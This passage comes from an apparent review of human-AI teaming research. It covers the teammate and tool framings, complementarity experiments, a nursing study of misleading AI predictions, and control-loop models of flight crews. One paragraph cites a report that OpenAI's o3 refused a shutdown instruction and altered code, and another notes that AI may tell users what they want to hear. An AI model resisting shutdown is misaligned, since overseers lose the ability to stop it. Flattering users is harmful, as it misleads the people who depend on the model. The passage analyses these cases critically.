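An agent could meet all of these requirements as either a colleague or a piece of equipment, and researchers disagree about which it should be. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Gao and co-author Wei Xu developed, which treats a person and an AI as two cognitive agents in one joint cognitive system. They share situation awareness, trust each other and make decisions together, but the person leads and has the final say. Gao and colleagues call the two partners equal in cognitive standing. This is in tension with human leadership, though a captain may also lead a navigator of equal intelligence.

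Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, concedes that AI is not yet an effective collaborator but wants designers to work towards one, with mutual trust and awareness between people and AI. Such an AI would monitor its user's state and intentions and sometimes act first. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, argue more strongly for treating AI as a teammate. They complain that information systems research mostly treats AI as a tool, and that people who hesitate to accept it as a team member underuse it.

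The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. According to Xu, he worries that it could mislead developers into building systems that people no longer control. Shneiderman's own framework measures automation and human control on separate scales, so a design can be high on both. In 2004, William Clancey argued that machines should count only as assistants, because a real collaborator has projects of its own and not just assigned tasks. Klein and colleagues sympathised, but kept the word "teamwork" because they thought it would help designers avoid unpleasant surprises. Lintern also objects to the idea of machines as team players.

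Hutchins's studies suggest another way to design the agent. The pilots in the cockpit he described coordinate partly through speed markers that both can see and check, and a designer could build machine intelligence into a similar shared instrument. For the database, this might be a list of the 1,200 customers with both addresses side by side and the model's suggested choice marked. The engineer could correct the list, and so could a warehouse worker who knows a customer. Nobody would need to converse with the model or wonder how it had interpreted their words.

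Designs can be more alike than the terms used to describe them. Johnson's team calls its robot a teammate, yet one of the team's most useful inventions was an instrument that the operator and robot shared. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot planned its steps from that. If the robot estimated its own position wrongly, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one in the picture. The operator could see the error at once and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

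The recommendations differ most over initiative. On the teammate view, an agent that finds 1,200 double addresses should report them, propose a solution and perhaps argue that the new database is badly designed. Klein and colleagues say a machine team player must be able to negotiate goals in this way. On the instrument view, the software should show the conflict and let the engineer decide what to do. This is safer if the agent's judgement is poor, but it wastes good judgement and works badly at 2 a.m., when nobody is looking at the screen.

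The two views also predict different mistakes. Lou and colleagues expect people who see a machine as a mere tool to delegate too little. Critics of the metaphor can reply that people who see it as a teammate will rely on it to remember and notice what a colleague would. The pilots who lost their altitude limits made this mistake, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone had described the automation to them as a teammate. Avoiding the word "teammate" is therefore not enough to prevent the mistake.

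Recent work partly supports each side. Lou and colleagues themselves note that an AI, unlike a human teammate, cannot be fully accountable for a decision, and that it may give users false confidence by telling them what they want to hear. These are serious defects in a colleague, who is most useful when saying that a plan won't work. They also make an AI a poor instrument, because a gauge's reading shouldn't depend on what its user wants to see.

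Gao and colleagues cite a May 2025 news report that OpenAI's o3 model refused an instruction to shut down and altered system code, and they conclude that the view of AI as a tool immediately fails in such a case. This does not follow, because a machine that nobody can switch off is dangerous, and calling it a partner doesn't make it easier to redirect. The report does show that designers cannot take directability for granted, whether they call AI a tool or a partner.

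Their experimental evidence is also less decisive than it looks. Members of the group gave drivers of automated cars a display of what the car had detected and what it predicted. They found that a better understanding between driver and car helped drivers adjust their trust as conditions changed, such as in heavier traffic. Gao and colleagues count this in favour of their framework, but Shneiderman could recommend the same display, since it is an instrument. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the field lacks the long-term data to tell whether people who work with AI lose skills or become dependent on it, which would matter a great deal in choosing between the two views.

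An experiment could separate the effect of the word "teammate" from the effect of the agent's design. All the engineers would use the same agent with the same displays and permissions, but half would hear it called a teammate and half a tool. The agent's report would leave out the 1,200 customers. If Shneiderman's worry is right, fewer engineers in the teammate group should find the omission. If Lou and colleagues are right, that group should hand over more of the work and finish sooner. Both could happen, and the shop would then have to weigh the time saved against the parcels lost.

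## How a combination can perform better or worse than its parts

The online shop can measure whether the engineer and the agent do better together than apart. The easier test is whether a person does better with the AI than without it. The harder test, complementarity, is whether they outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. A combination that passes only the easier test does no better than the AI alone.

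### Corrected and spoiled answers

Suppose the shop has 100 refund claims, each of which it should either pay or refuse. Working alone, the engineer judges 80 correctly and the AI 85, and at least one of them is right on 95. The rest follows from these numbers:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Engineer wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

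With only two possible answers, the engineer and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 25 claims. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, they can expect 70 + 12.5 = 82.5 correct answers. This score is halfway between their separate scores, better than the engineer's but worse than the AI's.

The AI is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, so the engineer has to settle more than 15 correctly for the combination to beat the AI. Each time she overrules it, she either corrects a mistake or spoils a right answer, so the combination does better only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. If she settled all 25 correctly, the combination would get 95 answers right.

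The limit of 95 assumes that they choose between the two answers they started with. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team's answer need not match either party's first one. If the engineer estimates the cost of an outage at £90,000, the AI estimates £120,000 and the true figure is £104,000, the average of their estimates, £105,000, is closer than either.

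The limit also depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the engineer's 20 mistakes included all 15 of the AI's, both would be wrong on those 15 claims, and no way of choosing between their answers could get more than the AI's 85 right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the overlap as a correlation, which is zero when the two parties' mistakes are unrelated. For the refund claims, the correlation is about 0.14, because both are wrong on 5% of claims, compared with the 3% expected by chance.

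Guo and colleagues argue that above some level of correlation, no rule that uses only the two answers and each party's confidence can outperform the better party. When both tend to err on the same cases, they mostly disagree on cases where both are unsure, so their confidence is little help in telling who is right. This reasoning is plausible. However, their formula for the threshold is an approximation for parties who are right about half the time, and for the refund claims it gives a threshold of 3.15, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Their result also doesn't cover discussions in which the parties arrive at a new answer.

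### The experiments up to mid-2023

The standard evidence on both tests comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). They screened 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74. These reported 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two combined, from which they took 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

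| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
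| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed people doing better with AI, so the gain of 0.64 may be an overestimate. They found no such signs for the loss of 0.23. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks probably isn't.

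Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In the second, people identified birds in pictures, and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Choosing at random whenever the person and the AI disagreed would have given 64% for the reviews and 77% for the birds. The participants therefore had some idea of when to trust the AI in both tasks, but on the reviews they did not judge this well enough to match the AI alone.

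Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. Another, simpler reason may be that people made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. People who were better than the AI could match the benchmark just by ignoring the AI, but those who were worse had to know to follow it.

Designers often try to help by showing how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer, but neither made a significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues thought it more promising to give the person and the AI separate parts of the task. However, only three experiments did this with a division fixed in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

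These figures describe an earlier period. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, and only about 10% involved creating something, which is now a very common use of AI. The analysis also excluded experiments in which either the person or the AI could not do the task alone, although a combination might be most useful in those cases.

### What later work found

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants had a chance to learn. Participants typically completed one session of about 30 cases, without practice or being shown the correct answers. This gave them no way to find out where the AI was weak. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

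Where participants received both explanations and the right answers, the average effect against the better party was +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations alone it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can find out which ones go with wrong answers. But no study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive the answers or not, so some other difference between the studies may have produced the gap. Berger and colleagues say that only such an experiment could settle the question. The finding would also be hard to apply where mistakes are discovered late or never. In the online shop, nobody discovered until the next morning that the agent's repair had caused double refunds.

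When people learn as they work, a score for one isolated decision can mislead. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose assessing the whole course of the work by adding up the results of every step. An AI that stops to ask a question loses time at that step but may keep the engineer from relying on it later when she shouldn't. They count a step as complementary if the two parties' actions together produce a better result than either action alone would have, given everything that has happened so far. A company deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know whether the engineer would have done better without it from the start. That is a different question, because by the thirtieth step she would have had a different history and perhaps learned more.

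*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured both the possible and the actual gain from combining people with an AI, using 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of the items. On another 12.7%, the AI was wrong but a committee of people without AI help was right, so a perfect router, which sent each item to whoever would get it right, would score 78.0%. Actual routing methods did not consistently improve accuracy. Giving people AI assistance did not solve the problem either, since assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

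The possible gain may be smaller than 12.7 points, because a perfect router also gains from lucky guesses. The committees were right on about 37% of the items that the AI got wrong. If the items were yes-or-no questions, random guessing would have gotten about half of them right. Estimating how much the committees knew that the AI didn't therefore requires knowing how many answers each item allowed.

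### A framework for dividing the thinking

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for designing combinations that pass the harder test. It divides a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, and adds coordination, which covers who decides what and how the other three fit together. In reasoning, the AI checks for inconsistencies and hidden assumptions, while people set the goals and take responsibility for the decision. In memory, the AI retrieves past decisions, while people check the sources and supply unwritten know-how. In attention, the AI monitors everything continuously, and people examine ambiguous cases. For example, a bank might have the AI score every loan application and leave the borderline ones to its officers.

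The framework's table of what AI and people each do well and badly looks rather like a new Fitts list, and it will become outdated for the same reason. Gonzalez and colleagues go further than Fitts by asking designers to specify how work passes between people and AI. For example, a team should agree on how low the AI's confidence must be before a person takes over, what happens when the two disagree, and a joint review after something goes wrong.

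Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains in classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty, where people and AI make different mistakes. But most of these are decision tasks, for which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses on average. Gonzalez and colleagues also want displays to show the AI's confidence and reasons, which made no significant difference in the same experiments. They could reply that most of those experiments were badly designed and that Berger and colleagues have shown one way to improve them. But their framework comes with no new data, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence behind it comes from laboratories and small trials.

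### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested what happens when an AI gives bad advice to users whose weaknesses differ from its own. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes the experiment, which they published in the journal npj Digital Medicine. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good participant would give high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

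Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of the display:

- no AI assistance
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations by the AI that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction did not significantly change these results, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

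The percentages describe changes in concern ratings, not in the number of patients participants judged correctly. The article does not give the formula, and there are at least two natural ways to read the percentages. Suppose participants without AI rate emergencies 7 and other patients 4 on average. If performance means the size of this 3-point gap, a 60% improvement widens it to 4.8 points and a 100% loss closes it. A 120% loss reverses it, so that participants worry slightly more about the patients who are fine. If performance instead means how close the ratings are to ideal ones, 100% worse means twice as far off, which might still leave a usable rating. The first reading fits better with the report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

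The participants' judgements moved towards the AI's prediction, including on cases they would have handled well alone. Before the experiment, the combination might have looked promising because neither the nurses nor the AI was better on every case, and the AI struggled with some that the nurses found easy. In the refund example, the same pattern allowed a score of up to 95, but that calculation assumes that the engineer would make the same 80 correct judgements after seeing the AI's answers.

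In the refund example, suppose the engineer sees the AI's answer first and adopts it on 12 of the 15 claims where only the AI is right, but also on 8 of the 10 where only she would have been right. She now gets 70 + 12 + 2 = 84 claims right. This is better than her own 80 but worse than the AI's 85, which is the usual result in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

Further analysis suggested that the participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how the participants thought about the patients, and that the losses did not come from laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. The ratings are weaker evidence for this explanation than for the losses themselves. The explanation may not matter much to the hospital, because telling nurses to try harder would fail in either case.

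The weak effect of the annotations casts doubt on a popular remedy. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the laboratory's first principle for designers is that a machine should show people how it fails to match the world, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. One way is to display the patient's data beside the prediction, so that a nurse can see when they don't match. The participants had such a display but mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. The data may need to be as prominent as the bar, or appear before it, but this would need testing.

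### What an average hides

The experiment is an example of joint activity testing, a method that the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Its unit of analysis is the person and the machine together. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes the method as measuring how the two perform together as the challenge increases. The tester chooses cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, has people work through them with and without the AI, and plots the results against the difficulty of the case instead of combining them into one score. If the curve falls gently, people are noticing the AI's failures and coping. A sudden drop means that the combination is brittle, however well it performs on easy cases.

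An average can look excellent in a brittle system. Suppose that a hospital has only two kinds of case and that nurses without AI do equally well on both. On one kind the AI's prediction is correct and improves their performance by 60%, and on the other it is misleading and worsens it by 110%. If 5 in 100 predictions are misleading, the average change is

0.95 × 60% − 0.05 × 110% = 51.5%

An administrator who sees only this figure will conclude that the AI improves care by half. The average would stay positive until about 35% of the predictions were misleading, even though the patients in the second group would be worse off than without the system.

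Some decisions still require an average. The ten cases in the experiment included some in which the AI performed at its worst, so they can't be used to estimate how often it misleads nurses in a real ward. A hospital deciding whether to use the system needs to know how much harm a misleading prediction does and how common such predictions are, but joint activity testing measures only the harm.

Morey and Rayo also want the curve to help predict performance in untested situations. This claim is more doubtful, because it requires the tester to rank cases by difficulty, including kinds of cases that have not yet occurred, and to assume that the trend continues beyond the tested range. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page for companies that might license the method, promises predictions beyond the test conditions and names brittleness as the danger to look for. But a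 smooth curve would fail to predict a sudden collapse. The method can reveal a collapse within the range it covers, which a test of the AI alone cannot do.

The laboratory thinks that even well-designed technologies need such tests. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists fourteen rules of thumb for machines that work with people, intended to support such things as noticing events and seeing a problem from another perspective. Rayo says a technology that follows the laboratory's design rules probably still isn't quite ready. Morey and colleagues are equally sceptical of correcting each fault as a test reveals it, because there will always be others and the corrections can introduce new ones.

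### Students, old records and an older kind of AI

The most obvious objection to the nursing study is that 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, and experienced nurses might trust their own judgement more. Morey and colleagues accounted for differences in clinical experience, and they cite studies in which years of experience did not reliably predict who could recover from an AI's mistakes. But their own experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about the effect of experience.

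Testing participants on past cases could make their performance look either worse or better than it would be on a ward. A nurse who doubts a prediction can examine the patient, take another reading or ask a colleague. Participants working from records could do none of this, so she may well catch mistakes that they missed. But she also has other patients and constant alarms, and a low-risk label gives her a reason not to check.

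The AI in the study was an early-warning tool that produced a percentage, not a language model that can answer questions. A nurse could ask a language model why it rated a patient low-risk, and the answer might show that it had not accounted for a rising heart rate. The answer might also be a fluent justification for a wrong prediction. There is little evidence from hospitals on which is more common. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, included 13 reports, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together on live tasks.

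None of these objections explains away the main result. They are reasons to expect a larger or smaller effect in other settings, which could be checked by running the same kind of test with experienced nurses and a current model.

### When the AI is much stronger

The engineer and the AI in the refund example are almost equally good. Suppose a later AI judges 990 of 1,000 claims correctly, while the engineer still judges 800 correctly, including six of the ten that the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 202 claims, and the AI is right on 196 of them. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, their score drops to her own 80%. To improve on the AI's score, she has to overrule it on more of the six claims it gets wrong than of the 196 it gets right. Very few people in her position could do this from their own judgement of the claims, which is wrong in 97% of the disagreements.

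A person might still contribute something that a second AI wouldn't. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared the scores that different pairs could reach if a perfect router chose whose answer to use on each item. Pairing people with either Sonnet or Gemini gave a higher possible score than pairing the two models with each other. This suggests that a model's mistakes overlap less with people's than with another model's. But these scores are upper limits, and the AI in the study was wrong on about a third of the items, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that is wrong on 1%.

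People are more likely to be useful for their knowledge than for their judgment. An AI doesn't learn which of a customer's two addresses is for parcels, or that a patient has turned grey since the last reading, just by becoming more capable. Someone who has such information can give it to the AI and let it answer again, which avoids the risk of her making answers worse on claims where she knows nothing extra. This works less well if the AI's output is deliberately misleading, because she then needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

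Accuracy is also the wrong measure when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it can be worth keeping a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average and cheaper. Suppose a hospital lets nurses raise the AI's risk rating but never lower it. In a month they raise 12 ratings, and two of those patients have emergencies that the AI missed. The nurses have corrected two ratings and made ten correct ones wrong, so the combination fails the harder test. The hospital still benefits if missing an emergency does more harm than five unnecessary checks.

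## Control as several loops running at once

Tests of complementarity score separate decisions, such as whether to pay a refund claim. But when pilots fly an airliner, each action they take changes the situation they face next, and so does the weather. Hollnagel and Woods defined joint cognitive systems by their ability to keep control of such a process, so they needed to explain what control consists of and how to recognise its loss.

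In 2003, Hollnagel and two engineers from the car industry, Nåbo and Lau, proposed in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* that a driver and car are together in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if they can avoid the unwanted outcomes of such conditions. They explain that the first part means being able to prevent unexpected conditions. A driver who falls asleep on a straight, empty road may meet nothing unexpected for several seconds, but lacks that ability and so is not in control.

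### The basic loop

Hollnagel and Woods took their basic control loop from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception and action as a cycle. A flight crew's understanding of the situation guides its actions. Those actions and outside events change what the aircraft does. Feedback about the change alters the crew's understanding, which guides the next action.

Suppose a crew is descending towards an airport on what it believes is the right path. A tailwind picks up, so the aircraft covers the ground faster and is soon too high for the distance left. The pilots see this on their displays, realise that the wind has changed, and descend more steeply. This is feedback control, because they correct an error after it appears. If they had asked about the wind earlier, they could have started down sooner and avoided the error. Engineers call this feedforward control, and people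 at work normally combine it with feedback.

### Four degrees of control

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model (COCOM), which he published in 1993, adds a scale for how orderly the control is. It has four modes:

| Mode | Goals | Time people think they have | How they judge results | How they choose the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Thoroughly | From predictions |
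| Tactical | Several, but limited | Enough | In detail | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two that compete | Barely enough | By concrete results | From habit or association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant | Too little | Hardly at all | At random |

When an engine warning comes on, a crew in tactical control follows the checklist for it. A crew in strategic control also considers how losing the engine would affect the choice of airport. In opportunistic control, the crew responds to whichever alarm is most noticeable, and in scrambled control, they may move one lever after another without waiting to see the effect of each.

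Available time, as people perceive it, matters most in this model. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* how panic can escalate. A wrong action uses up time and leaves people further from the goal, so they feel more rushed, while a correct action brings the goal closer and makes them feel they have more time for the next one. Perceived time also depends on their competence, the help they can call on and the displays in front of them, so two crews with the same ten minutes may work in different modes.

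Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, point out that Hollnagel and Woods did not consider any mode in the table better in itself. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft within seconds, for example, has no use for a thorough comparison of options. Hollnagel expected ordinary work to mix the opportunistic and tactical modes.

Stanton and colleagues ran what they consider the first independent test of COCOM. They asked 24 teams of four to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network for about an hour, and a researcher classified each minute of the recordings by control mode. Hollnagel had proposed that people usually move between neighbouring modes instead of jumping from, for example, strategic to scrambled. Of the 280 changes of mode, 275 were between neighbours. This is weaker evidence for his proposal than it seems, because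 someone who rates a recording minute by minute on a four-step scale will tend to record gradual changes whatever the scale measures.

Half the teams sat together, and half worked in separate rooms with telephones and video. Each team's display showed either a realistic picture of the network or an abstract diagram of its state. Teams that sat together spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the diagram, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the realistic picture. Some of the separated teams began with several minutes of silence.

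### Four loops at once

People can have some parts of their work under control and not others, which a single rating of orderliness does not show. Pilots, for example, can hold a perfect course towards an airport that is about to close. Hollnagel's Extended Control Model (ECOM) therefore has four loops running at once, each with the same form as the basic loop. The durations below come from Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau's version for driving.

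| Loop | What it does | Example from flying | Typical duration in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Sets and revises goals | Choosing the airport to land at | Minutes, mostly before the journey |
| Monitoring | Follows progress and makes plans | Working out a route to that airport | Ten minutes to the whole journey |
| Regulating | Turns plans into short tasks and target values | Setting the autopilot to a heading and speed | One second to a minute |
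| Tracking | Keeps to the target values | Moving the control surfaces to hold the heading | Under a second, repeated continuously |

Goals pass down through these loops. If fog closes the destination airport, the crew chooses another (targeting) and plans a route to it (monitoring). The route requires a new heading, which a pilot enters into the autopilot (regulating). The autopilot then turns the aircraft to that heading and holds it there (tracking). ECOM starts from a given top-level goal and doesn't cover whose goal it should be.

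Feedback passes from lower control loops to higher ones. Suppose an engine starts to vibrate while the autopilot is holding the speed. The pilots notice the vibration and choose a lower target speed. They then find that at this speed they will arrive with too little fuel in reserve, so they may have to choose a nearer airport. Most disturbances never get that far. For example, the autopilot can correct for a gust of wind without anyone having to change the plan.

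Other researchers had already divided driving into levels. John Michon, for example, distinguished planning a journey, manoeuvring and operating the controls, and wanted a model to explain how control switches between them. Hollnagel and colleagues objected that switching puts control on only one level at a time, whereas a driver can stay in lane, overtake a lorry and monitor the fuel at the same time. In their model, the driver and car are in control only if they keep control of every loop.

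The four loops belong to the joint system, so people and machines can divide them in different ways. In 2003 Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope for automation as high in tracking and low in monitoring and targeting, but people can now hand parts of the upper loops to AI agents too.

### Crews who met the unexpected

In 2026, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues applied both models to airline pilots in a full-flight simulator (*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*). They analysed 12 crews in a Boeing 747 and 10 in an Airbus A330. Each crew was a captain and a first officer, and the unit of analysis was the two pilots together with the automation.

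The 747 crews were approaching an airport after a long flight when the wind strengthened and shifted, forcing them to break off the landing and climb away. During the climb, the autopilot failed subtly and stopped following the heading they had set. Then the aircraft hit birds. One engine failed, and two others surged until the crew reduced their thrust. Each crew could return to the airport or diagnose the damage first.

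About nine minutes after the A330 crews took off from Amsterdam, the oil in one engine began to overheat. If they did nothing for two minutes, they received a warning to shut the engine down. Lightning then caused a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and made the automatic thrust control unreliable. The experimenters had invented this last failure, so no manual described it. Amsterdam was the more convenient airport for the airline, but a storm was about to close it. The weather was better elsewhere, for instance in Brussels.

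The researchers transcribed what the pilots said and did and assigned each activity to a loop. Three researchers developed the loop definitions using two crews, after trying versions with three and five loops, and revised them until they agreed on everything. Two of the researchers also judged which COCOM mode each 747 crew was in at each stage. They relied on the crew's available time and how it evaluated results and chose actions, because they found a crew's goals hard to count.

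Three industry experts separately marked each crew against a list of desirable actions, such as reducing thrust on the surging engines and not landing with a tailwind. Woltjer and colleagues give the modes and scores of nine of the 747 crews. These are the average scores when one groups the crews by their main mode:

| | Mainly tactical or strategic | Mainly opportunistic or scrambled |
|---|---|---|
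| Dealing with the engines | 62% (3 crews) | 34% (6 crews) |
| Second approach and landing | 63% (6 crews) | 25% (3 crews) |

The gap is large, but there are two reasons to expect one even if the modes explained little. Woltjer and colleagues chose these nine crews because their scores were near the top or the bottom, and leaving out the middle makes an association look stronger. The two measures also overlap, because the experts gave credit for reviewing options and assessing the runway, and the coders gave a higher mode for detailed evaluation. A crew that discussed its options therefore did well on both. Woltjer and colleagues ran no statistical test because they did not think the two scales were comparable enough.

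### What the better crews did

The descriptions of individual crews are more convincing than the averages. Crew 6 assessed the engines, acted, assessed the result, acted again and then summed up its situation. It scored 71% for the engines and 75% for the approach. Crew 5 discussed the engines at length without deciding anything, which left it too little time to act, and it scored 29% for the engines. Crew 12 acted at once with hardly any evaluation, then turned towards the runway early, which left it short of time. It scored 14% for the engines and 13% for the approach.

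Crew 11 shows that a mode describes how a crew works during a particular period, not how good the crew is. While the two pilots dealt with the engines, their discussion and actions were not coordinated, and they scored 29%. On the second approach, they gave themselves more time, looked further ahead and scored 75%.

Woltjer and colleagues conclude that the better crews moved often and regularly between loops. Crew 6, for example, had switched the autopilot off before the heading failure, so it never had that problem. Later it decided to switch the autopilot back on to reduce its workload, did so, and then checked that it was working properly. In weaker crews, a plan often led to no action, or a pilot noticed something about the engines that nobody considered when planning.

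The A330 crews differed mainly in where they landed. The four that chose Brussels did best on the experts' six items about anticipation. The other five for which Woltjer and colleagues give scores headed for Amsterdam, although one gave up after two attempts and went to Brussels. This result partly reflects the choice of airport itself, because "do not land at AMS" was one of the six items. Without that item the gap is smaller, with the Brussels crews scoring between 3 and 5 out of 5 and the others 2 or 3.

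In the first five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, planning and goal setting made up 76% of the Brussels crews' activities and 52% of the Amsterdam crews'. Planning more did not in itself help. Between that period and the last five minutes before the final choice of airport, the Amsterdam crews carried out 90 planning activities and the Brussels crews 23. Some Amsterdam crews had become stuck on short-term plans for the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and did not discuss other airports until they were close to Amsterdam, where the weather surprised them again. Others chose Amsterdam quickly, with little information. The Brussels crews asked about the weather at other airports early and needed much less time to decide.

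### Recording who does what, and when

ECOM sorts activities into loops, but different parties may do the noticing, deciding and acting within a single activity. Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework (2021) separates these three steps. An analyst marks each perception, decision and action as a point on a chart that resembles a musical score, with time running from left to right and six levels stacked vertically. A score of the checkout repair would show the engineer's decision to approve it, but no perception of the file comparison.

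*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) explains the six levels and applies them to drones that deliver parcels in a city. The top level is the frame, meaning the kind of situation people think they are dealing with, such as a problem of delivery times or of noise. The second level is the effects they want, such as safety, and the third is the values that count as good enough, such as how many near-conflicts are acceptable. The lower three levels are generic plans (such as a no-fly zone), the implementation of a plan in a particular place, and the physical steering of each drone.

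In their example, two delivery firms have hubs close together, and an operator tests the planned traffic in a simulator before allowing it to start. The whole episode takes 3 minutes and 23 seconds. These are some of its points:

| Time | Kind | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:16 | Perception | Generic plan | The operator saw that the firms' routes crossed |
| 0:16 | Decision | Frame | She treated this as a possible conflict between the firms |
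| 1:08 | Perception | Implementation | She saw conflicts in the simulated traffic |
| 1:33 | Decision | Values | She judged that there were enough to justify stepping in |
| 1:47 | Action | Generic plan | She gave each hub a zone closed to the other firm's drones |
| 2:15 | Perception | Implementation | She saw that conflicts remained between the hubs |
| 2:40 | Action | Implementation | She changed one firm's flight levels |
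| 3:23 | Decision | Frame | She concluded that the conflicts were resolved |

The operator goes through the same cycle four times, judging the situation at the upper levels, acting at the lower ones and inspecting the result. The score also shows that the software helps her with routes and predicted conflicts but displays nothing for the upper three levels. An operator who watches only for conflicts could easily approve a route over a crowded square, because the map shows no crowds.

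Lundberg and colleagues argue that giving operators freedom at one level of control can reduce their freedom at another. An air traffic controller can handle only about 7 to 15 ordinary aircraft at once. If operators could steer every drone, they would have no time to plan or to reconsider what kind of situation they were in, so the design doesn't let them steer drones at all. Choices at a higher level can also restrict what operators can do at a lower one. One of five people experienced in air traffic control who discussed the design with the researchers raised the case of an ambulance helicopter that might not land at the hospital. A reserved corridor would suit it well, but an operator can't create one if the software's designers provided only for free flight and no-fly zones.

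This demonstrates the method but is not yet evidence about operators, because the operator is fictional and the researchers played through the episode themselves in their simulator. They also left out the automated system's internal workings, so this score shows little about what the machine perceived or decided.

### Accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson also explains safety by control, but she starts from accidents. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) contrasts her approach with models that treat an accident as a chain of events, such as Heinrich's falling dominoes and Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which events pass through holes in successive defences. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from how the parts of a system interact, and asks what keeps it under control. In her accident model, STAMP, accidents happen when the system fails to enforce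 the limits that safety depends on, often because whoever is in charge has a wrong picture of the process.

Both approaches use layered loops in which someone acts on a process and learns from feedback. Leveson's layers are usually different bodies, with a regulator above an airline and the airline above its crews. In ECOM, the layers are different concerns that a crew has at the same time, and one pilot may deal with all of them. If the A330 flight had been real and had crashed at Amsterdam, an investigator using ECOM would ask why the pilots kept returning to the engines rather than to the choice of airport. An investigator using Leveson's model would also ask why nobody had told crews that the thrust control could fail in that way.

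Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management in nuclear power, name four conditions for successful control that apply to either investigation. Those in control need a model of the system, a way to observe it, a way to influence it, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The A330 crews had no model of the thrust failure because none of their manuals described it. They could observe the weather in Brussels by asking about it.

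### Whether anyone can code the loops reliably

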